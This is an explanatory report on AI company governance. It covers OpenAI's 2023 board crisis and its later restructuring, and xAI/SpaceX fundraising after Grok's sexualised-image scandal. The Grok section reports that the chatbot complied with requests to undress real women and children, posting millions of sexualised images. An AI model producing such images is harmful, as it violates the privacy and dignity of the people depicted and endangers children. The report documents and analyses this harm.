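The settlement gave Altman his job back but not his board seat. D'Angelo stayed on the board, while Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left it. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, became chair, and former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers took the other seat. The new board promised an independent review and gave Microsoft a non-voting observer seat. Altman told staff that OpenAI had lost no employees or customers (OpenAI). Heeter and Clark report in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that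 the tender offer was soon set to go ahead at the same $86 billion valuation.

### Why the directors dismissed him

Early reports described a dispute about how quickly OpenAI should commercialise its technology and how to limit harm to the public (Fortune, 2023). Shear denied that Altman had lost his job over safety. In December Toner also said the dismissal was about trust rather than AI safety, according to Fortune (2023).

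But the directors' later examples concern both Altman's honesty and safety. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book excerpt by the journalist Keach Hagey, reports that Altman told the board in winter 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. In November 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without the committee's review, and Toner testified that Altman had told the board the model didn't need one (Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*). Toner said in 2024 that inaccurate information from Altman had made it "basically impossible" for the board to know how well the company's safety processes worked (Kelly, *Former OpenAI exec claims ‘toxic atmosphere’ and ‘outright lying’ prompted Altman coup*).

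Other complaints had less to do with safety. Toner and McCauley found out about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Altman described the launch as a research preview of existing technology and said the board had been discussing a chat product for months. Toner also alleged that Altman lied to other directors to try to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that praised Anthropic's approach to safety over OpenAI's (Fortune (2024)).

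Some of Altman's senior colleagues supported the directors' account. Sutskever had written a report for the board accusing him of "a consistent pattern of lying" (Piedmont Exedra, 2026). Murati testified that Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Altman blamed "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (Wang, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026). Nadella, who said the board never gave him a clear explanation, suspected "jealousies" (Courthouse News, *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*).

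The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, they found that a breakdown in trust had led to the dismissal, and that the board's original statement had accurately described its reasons. They also found that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety, security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. They concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

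The summary supports the view that the directors sincerely distrusted Altman, but it contains no finding on whether he had misled them. OpenAI never published the full findings, and Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. The trial testimony is also biased, because Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a competitor, was suing to remove Altman, and his lawyers chose which parts of the former directors' recorded testimony to play. The jury found that Musk had sued too late (The American Lawyer's *Litigators of the Week* (2026)), so the verdict did not resolve whether Altman had been honest.

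The most plausible account is that the directors dismissed Altman because they didn't believe what he told them, including what he told them about safety. This account is compatible with WilmerHale's finding if the directors had no particular dangerous product in mind.

### Did capital defeat safety?

Investors could not outvote OpenAI's board, and their lobbying over the weekend did not work. The staff were a much bigger threat to the board, because OpenAI would have been worth very little without its researchers. Meyer (2023), in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*, noted that the directors behind the dismissal were either out or "severely chastened".

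Employees also had a lot of money at stake. The tender offer would have let them and other holders sell up to $1 billion of shares, perhaps more, which was only about 1% of the company. Microsoft's $25 billion estimate was nearly twice what it had invested in OpenAI and comes to about $32 million for each of the 770 employees, although some would have received far more than others. The 2019 structure had kept most directors from owning a stake in the company, but it gave stakes to the employees those directors depended on. McCauley testified that she had thought the nonprofit was "structured to resist pressure from investors" (Piedmont Exedra). It may have been, but it had no comparable protection against pressure from staff.

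An employee who quits alone gives up unvested shares and probably changes nothing. When almost everyone threatens to quit, staying becomes the riskier choice, because shares in an empty company are nearly worthless. Microsoft's offer to match what employees would lose made leaving even less risky financially. Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus" for the board and "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats". Capital therefore mattered, mostly because it gave the staff somewhere to go. The offer may not have been decisive, because without it Altman might have started his own company and taken many of them with him. Nadella said he made the offer partly to prevent that.

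Employees also had reasons other than money to sign the letter. Many were loyal to Altman, and some may not have wanted to be among the few who refused. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she feared that the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety (SarkariForms). The 97% figure is therefore weak evidence of how many employees were protecting their shares, or how many disagreed with the directors about safety. The staff restored a chief executive whose board thought he resisted oversight, using the same kind of power that Google's staff had used in 2018 to get their company out of military work.

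The directors also handled the dismissal badly. WilmerHale found that they acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry or any warning to important stakeholders, and hadn't expected to destabilise the company. The directors asked employees to accept the loss of a popular leader, and risk a great deal of money, without showing them the evidence. A board that had prepared the staff and Microsoft might have kept Altman out with the same legal powers. It's hard to be confident about this, since the employees might have backed him anyway.

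Legally, the directors could have refused to reinstate Altman. But many of OpenAI's researchers would probably have moved to Microsoft, where the nonprofit would have had no authority over them. Sutskever said he voted to bring Altman back because he feared OpenAI would otherwise be destroyed, and called the vote "a Hail Mary". For a director who cared mainly about safety, reinstating Altman may have been the better of two bad options.

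### What changed afterwards

In March 2024 Altman rejoined the board with three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo. Nadella had suggested Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, during the crisis. Nadella testified that he had proposed mostly business leaders because he "didn't think the challenge was safety". Campbell worried that the new directors had less safety experience than those they replaced. But investors did not get voting seats, and OpenAI adopted a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous whistleblower hotline.

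The board later gained a safety committee, which restored some of its lost expertise. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the for-profit company's. Sutskever left in May 2024, and OpenAI soon disbanded the Superalignment team, which researched how to control AI far more capable than today's. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Sutskever, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The crisis may have contributed to these departures, but they came six months after it, and other disagreements could explain them.

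The crisis did no visible damage to OpenAI's valuation. The most useful evidence is the price in a share sale, which valued the company at $86 billion both before and after the crisis. But the buyers had negotiated that price before the dismissal, and Altman was back by the time the sale resumed, so it isn't evidence of what they would have paid for an OpenAI run by someone else. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. Its revenue was growing very quickly, so the increase is only weak evidence of what investors thought of the crisis.

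According to The Fletcher School, the money from that funding round would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional for-profit company without caps on investors' returns. Investors may have become warier of the nonprofit's control after the events of 2023, but they had good financial reasons to want the caps removed anyway.

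## OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation

According to press reports, OpenAI had two years to change its structure before the $6.6 billion it raised in October 2024 turned into debt. It completed the change a year early. The new structure removed the caps on investors' returns, but the nonprofit still chooses all of OpenAI's directors.

### Why investors wanted a new structure

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation with "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". The nonprofit would have become a large shareholder without control, and would have funded charitable work in fields such as health care and education.

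SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, soon gave OpenAI a more urgent reason to convert. In spring 2025 it agreed to lead a funding round of up to $40 billion, but disclosed that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. According to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), SoftBank wanted a for-profit corporation without a cap.

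The caps would matter most if OpenAI became enormously valuable. Under the 2019 structure, investors and employees were entitled to nearly all the profits up to the caps. Under the structure OpenAI adopted in 2025, investors and employees own 74% of the company and nothing limits their returns. OpenAI did not publish the details of the caps, but suppose they added up to $1 trillion. If the company eventually paid out $1.2 trillion, investors and employees would get about $1 trillion under the old structure and $888 billion under the new one. If it paid out $5 trillion, they would still get $1 trillion under the old structure, but $3.7 trillion under the new one. They break even when:

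0.74 × total payout = total caps

total payout = 1.35 × total caps

(This ignores any shares that OpenAI issues later.) Investors who wanted the caps removed were therefore betting that OpenAI would become extremely profitable, which is the outcome the caps were meant to cover.

Investors had other reasons to want the conversion. In 2023, a board that owed them no fiduciary duty had put their whole investment at risk. Ordinary shares are also easier to value than shares with capped returns, and much easier to sell in a public offering.

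### The opposition

Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, began reviewing OpenAI's plans on 9 October 2024, two months before the company announced them in detail. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of such nonprofits. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Jennings hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, and worked with Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, who supervises charitable assets held in that state.

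Elon Musk was already suing OpenAI. He had given it $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018. He dropped his first lawsuit in June 2024 and filed a similar one in August. In March 2025 the judge declined to block the conversion before a trial. The next month twelve former employees asked the court to accept a brief arguing that the nonprofit's control was essential to OpenAI's mission.

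Other opponents wrote to the attorneys general. They included Not For Private Gain, a coalition that includes former OpenAI staff, and the consumer group Public Citizen. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged them to reject a plan to give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake, and argued that the whole enterprise had clearly operated as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023.

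On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The caps would still go.

Most of the evidence suggests that the attorneys general were responsible for this change. OpenAI told its employees that it had dropped the original plan after conversations with "civic leaders" and the attorneys general's offices, and the Delaware Department of Justice credits "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Neither account is neutral, since elected officials like to take credit and OpenAI was unlikely to give any to Musk, who was suing it. But the attorneys general also had the most power. OpenAI needed them not to object, whereas Musk had just failed to get the conversion blocked.

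The civil society groups may have influenced the outcome through their arguments to the attorneys general. Not For Private Gain sent another letter on 12 May with its concerns about the revised plan. By its count, the October agreements contained 20 concessions, which addressed many but far from all of those concerns. This is consistent with the letters having influenced the officials, but government lawyers could easily have thought of the same demands themselves.

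Investors got the change SoftBank had asked for. They seem to have cared more about the caps on their returns than about who appointed the directors, which probably made a compromise easier.

### The October 2025 agreements

OpenAI completed the conversion on 28 October 2025, two months before SoftBank's deadline. The for-profit arm became OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation.

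The OpenAI Foundation received 26% of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion, which implies a valuation of $500 billion. Microsoft held 27%, and other investors and employees held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also received a warrant for more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. If the number of shares stayed the same, a tenfold rise would value the company at about $5 trillion.

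It is hard to tell whether this was a good deal for the nonprofit. Its stake was worth much more than the $30 billion under discussion in January 2025, but it gave up its right to all profits above the caps. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) points out that OpenAI disclosed neither the details of the caps nor the number of shares in the warrant, so outsiders can't compare what the nonprofit received with what it gave up. The group also worries that the warrant rewards the Foundation for speed when the public might benefit more from caution. The 26% stake gives the Foundation a similar incentive, though without a deadline.

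Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, although OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until someone verifies that OpenAI has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), whichever comes first. Under the old structure, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology had excluded AGI, which left the nonprofit free to keep AGI off the market. Not For Private Gain called the loss of that arrangement "poignant".

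The Foundation's main power is its sole right to appoint the company's directors, which it holds through a special class of shares called Class N. It can also remove them. The other shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, which at first meant two of the seven directors. Fried and Reiter think the shareholders' removal power has "little bite" because the Foundation can immediately choose the replacements. Microsoft could probably block such a vote by itself, since its 27% of the company is about 36% of the shares that the Foundation doesn't own.

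The Foundation's approval is also necessary before the company can change its stated mission, sell itself or create new shares that vote on directors.

On most matters, OpenAI's directors have the usual balancing duty of a public benefit corporation. On safety and security, however, the company's charter requires them to consider only the mission, and they "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders". The rule doesn't explicitly cover other matters on which profit and the mission might conflict, such as lobbying.

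The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order the company to reduce a risk or halt the release of a model, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, can attend all the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. According to the California Attorney General (2025), the committee also has an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security decisions. The full extent of this right is unclear because the Foundation board's September 2024 resolution defining the committee's powers is not public.

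OpenAI made various other promises to the two states:

- A majority of the company's directors must be independent, although the board itself decides who counts as independent.
- Within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, must have no seat on the company's board.
- The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.
- It must give the Foundation reasonable access to its research, models and staff without charge.
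- It must continue to reduce the risks its products pose to teenagers.

OpenAI also agreed to use the principles in the OpenAI Charter, an older document separate from the company's legal charter. In it, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called the document "one of the key concessions", but Not For Private Gain notes that the promise would have to be in the company's certificate of incorporation to be legally binding.

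### Who can enforce the agreements

Only the Foundation, the two attorneys general and some large shareholders have the right to enforce any of this, so most people whom an unsafe model could harm have no way to do so.

| Protection | Who can enforce it | How | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foundation's control of the board | The Foundation's directors | They appoint and remove the company's directors | Nearly all of them sit on both boards |
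| Power to halt a release | The Safety and Security Committee | It withholds approval or orders the company to act | Part of its mandate is secret |
| Mission-only rule for safety | The Foundation, and indirectly the attorneys general | The Foundation replaces directors who break the rule; the states can act if it fails to | Outsiders rarely see how directors reach a decision |
| Promises to California | California's attorney general | A case in San Francisco Superior Court | The state may lack the staff or the will |
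| Promises to Delaware | Delaware's attorney general | Court action on behalf of the nonprofit's beneficiaries | Same as for California |
| Balance between profit and mission on other matters | Shareholders with at least 2% of the company | A lawsuit against the directors | Directors have very wide discretion |

At the $852 billion valuation OpenAI had reached by May 2026, a 2% stake was worth about $17 billion.

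The overlap between the boards is probably the most serious weakness. When the Foundation's directors assess the company's directors, they are mostly assessing themselves. They must take annual training on their duties to each organisation, but the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it.

OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance" and lets the mission and commercial success advance together. This explanation has some merit, since a Foundation board of complete outsiders might know too little about the company to control it. The directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 complained of that problem. But shared directors can only help if the mission and commercial success usually call for the same decisions, and the mission-only rule exists because the two sometimes conflict.

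The attorneys general can monitor the directors. Senior managers must be available to meet California's officials every quarter, and members of the Foundation's mission committee must be available twice a year. California can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review major changes to the structure. The agreement lasts until both sides consent in writing to end it. In principle, either attorney general could sue the Foundation's directors for letting the company release a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

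Fried and Reiter doubt that they would. They suggest that the attorneys general may lack "the will, the means or the political clout". State charity regulators also have many other organisations to supervise. A court case over a model's safety would be technically difficult and would probably come after the model was released.

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit. The board did try to impose its judgement in 2023 when it dismissed Altman, but he returned within five days, so the episode supports Weissman's claim more than it refutes it.

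### Musk's day in court

Musk's lawsuit could have undone the conversion. He asked the court to end OpenAI's for-profit status and remove Altman from the board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. He also sought a payment to OpenAI's charitable arm, which The Decoder (2026) put at $134 billion.

In a three-week trial in Oakland, California, Musk accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of turning a charity he had funded into a source of private wealth. Brockman disclosed during the trial that his stake was worth about $30 billion. OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever, and that Musk, who now owned a competitor, was suing because he hadn't been able to control the company (AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)).

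On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, so they did not decide whether his claims had merit. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* gives the deadline as three years. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that the finding also meant the jurors did not need to consider whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI's founders breach a charitable trust. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims the same day.

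The ruling left the 2025 structure unchanged. It removed an obstacle to a public offering but did not establish that the conversion was lawful or fair to the nonprofit. Musk complained that he had lost on a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the jury's finding about the deadline was factual and supported by substantial evidence (Fortune (2026)).

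The lawsuit doesn't seem to have deterred investors. OpenAI's valuation rose from about $500 billion at the conversion to $852 billion by the time of the verdict, while the case was pending and the Foundation was still in control. Investors might have paid more without the lawsuit or the Foundation's control, but nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether they demanded a discount or how large it was.

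### The ice cream precedent

Critics of OpenAI's structure mostly worry that the Foundation will give in to investors. Fried and Reiter, of Harvard Law School, agree that it might, but they mainly argue that directors who answer to nobody can also do too much and harm both investors and the mission. The only earlier company they found that gave self-appointed "guardians" similar power over investors is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

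When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would choose its own successors and protect the brand's "social mission". The arrangement worked quietly until July 2021, when the board announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's licence. Several US states sold their Unilever investments in response, and the board and Unilever went to court. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee the permanent right to sell the ice cream, which was the opposite of what the directors wanted.

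*Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Unilever's market value fell by $20 billion to $26 billion in the months after the announcement. The shares fell by more than a fifth in the first six months, but Unilever also faced rising costs and made a very unpopular attempt to buy GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business in that period, so the loss in market value shouldn't be read as the cost of the boycott.

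Fried and Reiter argue that OpenAI's directors made the same kind of mistake in 2023, when they put investors at risk by dismissing Altman. He returned, and most of the directors lost their seats. Several researchers known for caution later left to start competitors. Fried told Gioino that the directors' attempt to make OpenAI safer seems to have made it less safe.

This comparison is suggestive, but it rests on two companies. It also works best if the directors dismissed Altman for the sake of safety, which the law firm that investigated the dismissal did not find. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the directors may simply have disliked him, and argue that the results were bad whatever the motive. They can't show that OpenAI would have been safer if the board had left Altman alone, since some of the researchers might have left anyway. (Fried also discloses that he was an expert witness in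 a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.)

The later history of Ben & Jerry's somewhat supports the opposite worry, that guardians are too weak. Unilever spun off its ice cream business in 2025, and the new owner introduced term limits that disqualified the board's chair and two other independent directors. The rest resigned rather than sign the owner's code of conduct. The former directors are challenging the changes in court, but the owner succeeded in removing its guardians, at least temporarily.

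For the next few years, Fried and Reiter also expect OpenAI's Foundation to be too lenient, if anything. The current directors were presumably chosen partly because they seemed unlikely to repeat the 2023 crisis. Competitors have caught up, so the public would gain less if OpenAI alone slowed down. Engineers could take an abandoned project to another company. The Foundation also has more money to give away when the company does well. But Fried and Reiter think the risk of another crisis will grow in the long run, as new directors replace the current ones and circumstances change. When Ben & Jerry's was sold in 2000, for example, nobody expected its board to fight its owner over Israel.

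One recommendation is a structure closer to Anthropic's, in which a large enough majority of shareholders can remove the guardians. That would protect investors from a reckless board but make it harder for a good board to resist them.

Gioino's article contains no response from OpenAI to these arguments. In the article, Fried said it "wouldn't surprise" him if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement if its structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation. He added that Sam Altman "seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants."

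OpenAI has since postponed its IPO, so the situation Fried described has not arisen yet. Outsiders might not hear about a request immediately, because the agreement requires OpenAI to notify California's attorney general, but not the public, of major changes. California would have to consent in writing to end the agreement.

The Foundation could also give up much of its power without renegotiating anything. It controls the company's directors only as long as it holds the Class N shares, and under the agreement its own board decides whether to give them up. The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control. The agreement gives the attorney general no explicit veto over the change, so if California objected, it would have about three weeks to persuade the Foundation's directors or take them to court.

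## Grok's sexualised images and the money raised by xAI and SpaceX

Sexualised images made by xAI's chatbot Grok publicly harmed a very large number of people outside the company, whereas OpenAI's governance disputes mostly concerned its own staff and investors. Yet within six months of the scandal's start, xAI had raised billions of dollars, merged with Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, and gone public as part of the merged company in what was then the biggest stock market listing in history.

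### What Grok produced

xAI had owned the social network X since March 2025, and people could give Grok instructions in public posts there. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* covers the period after 29 December 2025, when X launched a feature for editing pictures with Grok. Users asked it to undress real women and children in photographs, or to put them in bikinis or sexual poses. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly.

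The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or 190 a minute. The group randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok generated in that period (Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*). An AI-assisted review classed 12,995 images in the sample, or 65%, as sexualised (The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*).

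With a sample that large, chance could shift the total by only about 30,000 images either way. The estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is much less precise because it corresponds to only about 100 images in the sample, so the true figure could easily be between 18,000 and 28,000. Classification errors are probably a bigger problem than chance, because software had to judge which images were sexualised and who looked like a child. The total also includes all kinds of sexualised images, so some may show invented people.

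*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), written for the New York Times, gives a separate estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The nonprofit's figure for women was almost 2 million. The two estimates could share some errors, but it is unlikely that both are wildly wrong.

### Which pressure came before which change

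Governments reacted within days. The table lists the main steps in 2026 and what the company changed.

| Date | Pressure | Change by the company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 January | Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, demands an explanation from X by 9 January | |
| 9 January | Ofcom's deadline | X limits the feature to paying users |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok | |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | |
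| 14 January | California's attorney general opens an investigation | X restricts the editing of real people's pictures |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens a formal investigation | |
| February | Ireland's data protection regulator opens an inquiry | |
| By 14 October | Ofcom tells X that unverified accounts can sometimes see pornography meant for adults | X closes the gap |

Ofcom's demand, which RTTNews describes in *UK's Ofcom Launches Probe Into X Over Online Safety Concerns*, came before the first restriction. The country blocks and Ofcom's formal investigation came before the second. Regulators may have forced both changes, but X also faced public disgust and the risk that Apple and Google could remove its app from their stores. Only the October change has a documented cause. Ofcom says X made it in response to the regulator's concerns, which were not directly related to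 the reports about Grok.

After X imposed its restrictions on 14 January, the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed pictures of real people. Ofcom had warned that UK law limited what it could do about standalone chatbots (Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*). The company's rules were therefore looser where Ofcom had less power, which suggests that regulation mattered. However, X was also where most people saw the images, so a company worried only about its reputation might have done the same.

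Musk continued to favour a permissive product. In March he said of xAI's image generator, "if it's allowed in an R-rated movie, it's allowed in Grok Imagine" (PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's spicy mode as a risk*).

The British case is still open. Ofcom narrowed it on 14 October to X's duties to protect people from illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Those duties cover intimate images shared without consent and child sexual abuse material, so the most serious allegations about Grok remain under investigation. Ofcom had not reached a provisional finding. Britain's data protection regulator has its own investigation, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*.

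Indonesia and Malaysia restored access to Grok within a few weeks. California's attorney general demanded on 16 January that xAI stop producing the images, and private lawsuits began the same month. In June, SpaceX told investors that US and foreign investigations into the images were continuing, along with proposed class actions. The legal costs it described in August included those from lawsuits over the images (Swift, 2026, *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP*).

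### Three deals in six months

xAI announced on 6 January, with the scandal at its height, that it had raised $20 billion, $5 billion more than its target. The investors included Valor Equity Partners, Fidelity and the Qatar Investment Authority, as well as the chip maker Nvidia. Press reports put xAI's valuation at about $230 billion.

SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February. The deal valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion, including about $250 billion for xAI, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). On paper, xAI's value had risen during the controversy over Grok's sexualised images. But Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller, so the price is weak evidence of what an independent investor would have paid.

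SpaceX's flotation in June was a better test of investor confidence. The company sold 555.6 million shares at $135 each and raised $75 billion, a record for an IPO at the time (Bloomberg Law, *SpaceX IPO Raises $75 Billion in Biggest Debut of All Time*, 2026). The banks running the sale also had an option to buy another 83.3 million shares. *Here's how SpaceX's debut stacks up against other major IPOs* (Munis, 2026) put the total proceeds at $85.7 billion and the valuation at $1.75 trillion.

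Investors asked for about five times as many shares as SpaceX offered in its IPO, according to CNBC figures in 24/7 Wall St.'s *SpaceX Raises Record $75 Billion in Historic IPO, Reaches $1.8 Trillion Valuation* (2026). The shares closed 19% above the offer price on the first day (Michigan Public, 2026), and by the following Monday the company was worth more than $2.4 trillion.

### What SpaceX told investors about Grok

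SpaceX warned investors in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a version of its prospectus from 1 June, that Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode carried heightened risks, including "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery", lawsuits, and a backlash from users or advertisers. It also disclosed investigations into allegations that people had used its AI to make explicit images without consent, or to sexualise children. Regulators might respond by cutting off access to some markets, which the company said "has occurred in the past".

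The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026), a Reuters report on an earlier version of the prospectus, noted that it was unclear whether SpaceX as a whole could lose access to a market or only xAI. The difference matters because Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, operates around the world. The prospectus includes a precedent from August 2024, when Brazil's Supreme Court froze Starlink's assets in the country over alleged violations of Brazilian law by X, which SpaceX didn't own at the time.

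As of December, SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses, partly because of complaints about Grok's sexualised images (Zeff and Dave (2026), in *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*). By August the figure was $354 million, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). The fall doesn't necessarily mean that the Grok cases had become less serious, since the total covers many disputes and would fall if SpaceX paid a settlement. The total also includes only losses that are "probable and reasonably estimable", so it would leave out a large but uncertain loss.

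### Why investors did not seem to mind

The simplest explanation for the January round is that investors had agreed to the terms before the scandal. xAI announced the deal only eight days after X launched the editing feature, and investors rarely negotiate a $20 billion purchase that quickly. Press reports in November had described a $15 billion round at a valuation of $230 billion, though Musk denied one of the reports. Investors could still have tried to withdraw in early January, but the full scale of the problem was not public until the estimates came out on 22 January. The round is therefore very weak evidence that investors didn't care about the scandal.

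The same explanation cannot work for the flotation, because its buyers had known about the scandal for five months. They may have concluded that it threatened only a small part of SpaceX. At the merger, xAI made up a fifth of the combined company's value:

xAI's share = $250 billion ÷ $1,250 billion = 20%

If the scandal had cut xAI's value by a tenth, the combined company would have lost only 2% of its value. SpaceX's shares rose more than 18% on their first day, so nobody could have spotted a loss that small in the share price.

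Even within the AI business, some revenue did not depend on Grok's behaviour. SpaceX rents spare computing capacity to other companies, including Anthropic, and Grok's offensive pictures are unlikely to reduce Anthropic's need for data centres. SpaceX's revenue was $7.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and AI computing and satellite internet brought in more than its space business (The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*).

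This explanation is weakened by the fact that SpaceX sold itself to investors as an AI company. It said AI made up 93% of its $28.5 trillion potential market, mostly in software for businesses (Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026)). Investors who believed that should have worried about whether businesses would buy software from the makers of Grok. They may have thought corporate customers would forget the scandal, or they may have valued the rockets and satellites more than SpaceX did in its pitch.

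Fines were also small compared with the company. Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Suppose, as an extreme case, that it could take 10% of everything SpaceX earns in a year. At the second quarter's rate:

fine = 10% × 4 × $7.8 billion = $3.1 billion

That is less than 0.2% of the valuation at the flotation, and the $530 million reserve was about 0.03%. SpaceX also had $51.3 billion in cash at the end of September (SpaceX, 2026). Even if several regulators fined the company at once, the fines would all have to be very large to make much difference to a shareholder.

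A court order blocking X in Britain would hurt the company more than a fine, but it is a distant threat. Griffiths (2026), in *Online Safety Act*, a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee, says that the court process isn't particularly quick and that the regulator can begin it only while a site is still breaking the rules. A company that stops breaking the rules soon after a scandal can therefore avoid being blocked, even if it has already done a great deal of harm.

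Musk's control of SpaceX is a good explanation for the lack of pressure from shareholders, but not for the high share price. His Class B shares carry ten votes each, and their holders elect a majority of the board. SpaceX warned investors that Musk could decide any matter that needed shareholder approval. A fund that disliked "Spicy" mode therefore could not remove it by voting. But nobody had to buy the shares, and investors normally pay less for shares that give them no influence, so Musk's control on its own should have lowered the price, if it had any effect.

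Some investors may have wanted Musk in charge. The Nightly's *Shares in Elon Musk's SpaceX gain almost 20 per cent* describes "retail fans of Musk" among the happy buyers, and ordinary savers received about 20% of the shares, far more than in most flotations. SpaceX had also lost nearly $5 billion the year before, so its price depended on great confidence in its future. But most of the shares went to institutions. BlackRock alone sought at least $5 billion worth, and large funds may have had more conventional reasons to want a company that dominates rocket launches. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) makes a similar point about why SpaceX is hard to compare with Anthropic, whose shares fell back soon after trading began. There is no good way to tell how much of the demand for SpaceX shares came from confidence in Musk rather than in the company's rocket business.

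The small sums at stake seem to best explain the flotation, and the timing of the negotiations the January round. Investors may still have demanded a discount because of Grok, without which SpaceX would have sold its shares for even more. There was no public share price in January, so an event study of the scandal itself is impossible.

SpaceX's later share price is weak evidence too. The company published its $354 million reserve on 4 August, the same day as its first quarterly results, and the shares then fell by as much as 11%. The results are a much more likely cause than the reserve. At the flotation valuation, an 11% fall would be a loss of about $190 billion, more than 500 times the reserve, and the reserve was lower than the one SpaceX had disclosed before the flotation.

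### xAI's abandoned public benefit status

xAI once had a legal commitment that might have applied to a scandal like this one. Musk founded it in Nevada in 2023 as a public benefit corporation, with a duty to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment". Under Nevada law, an outsider had to assess its compliance every year, and xAI had to publish a report on its public impact (The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*).

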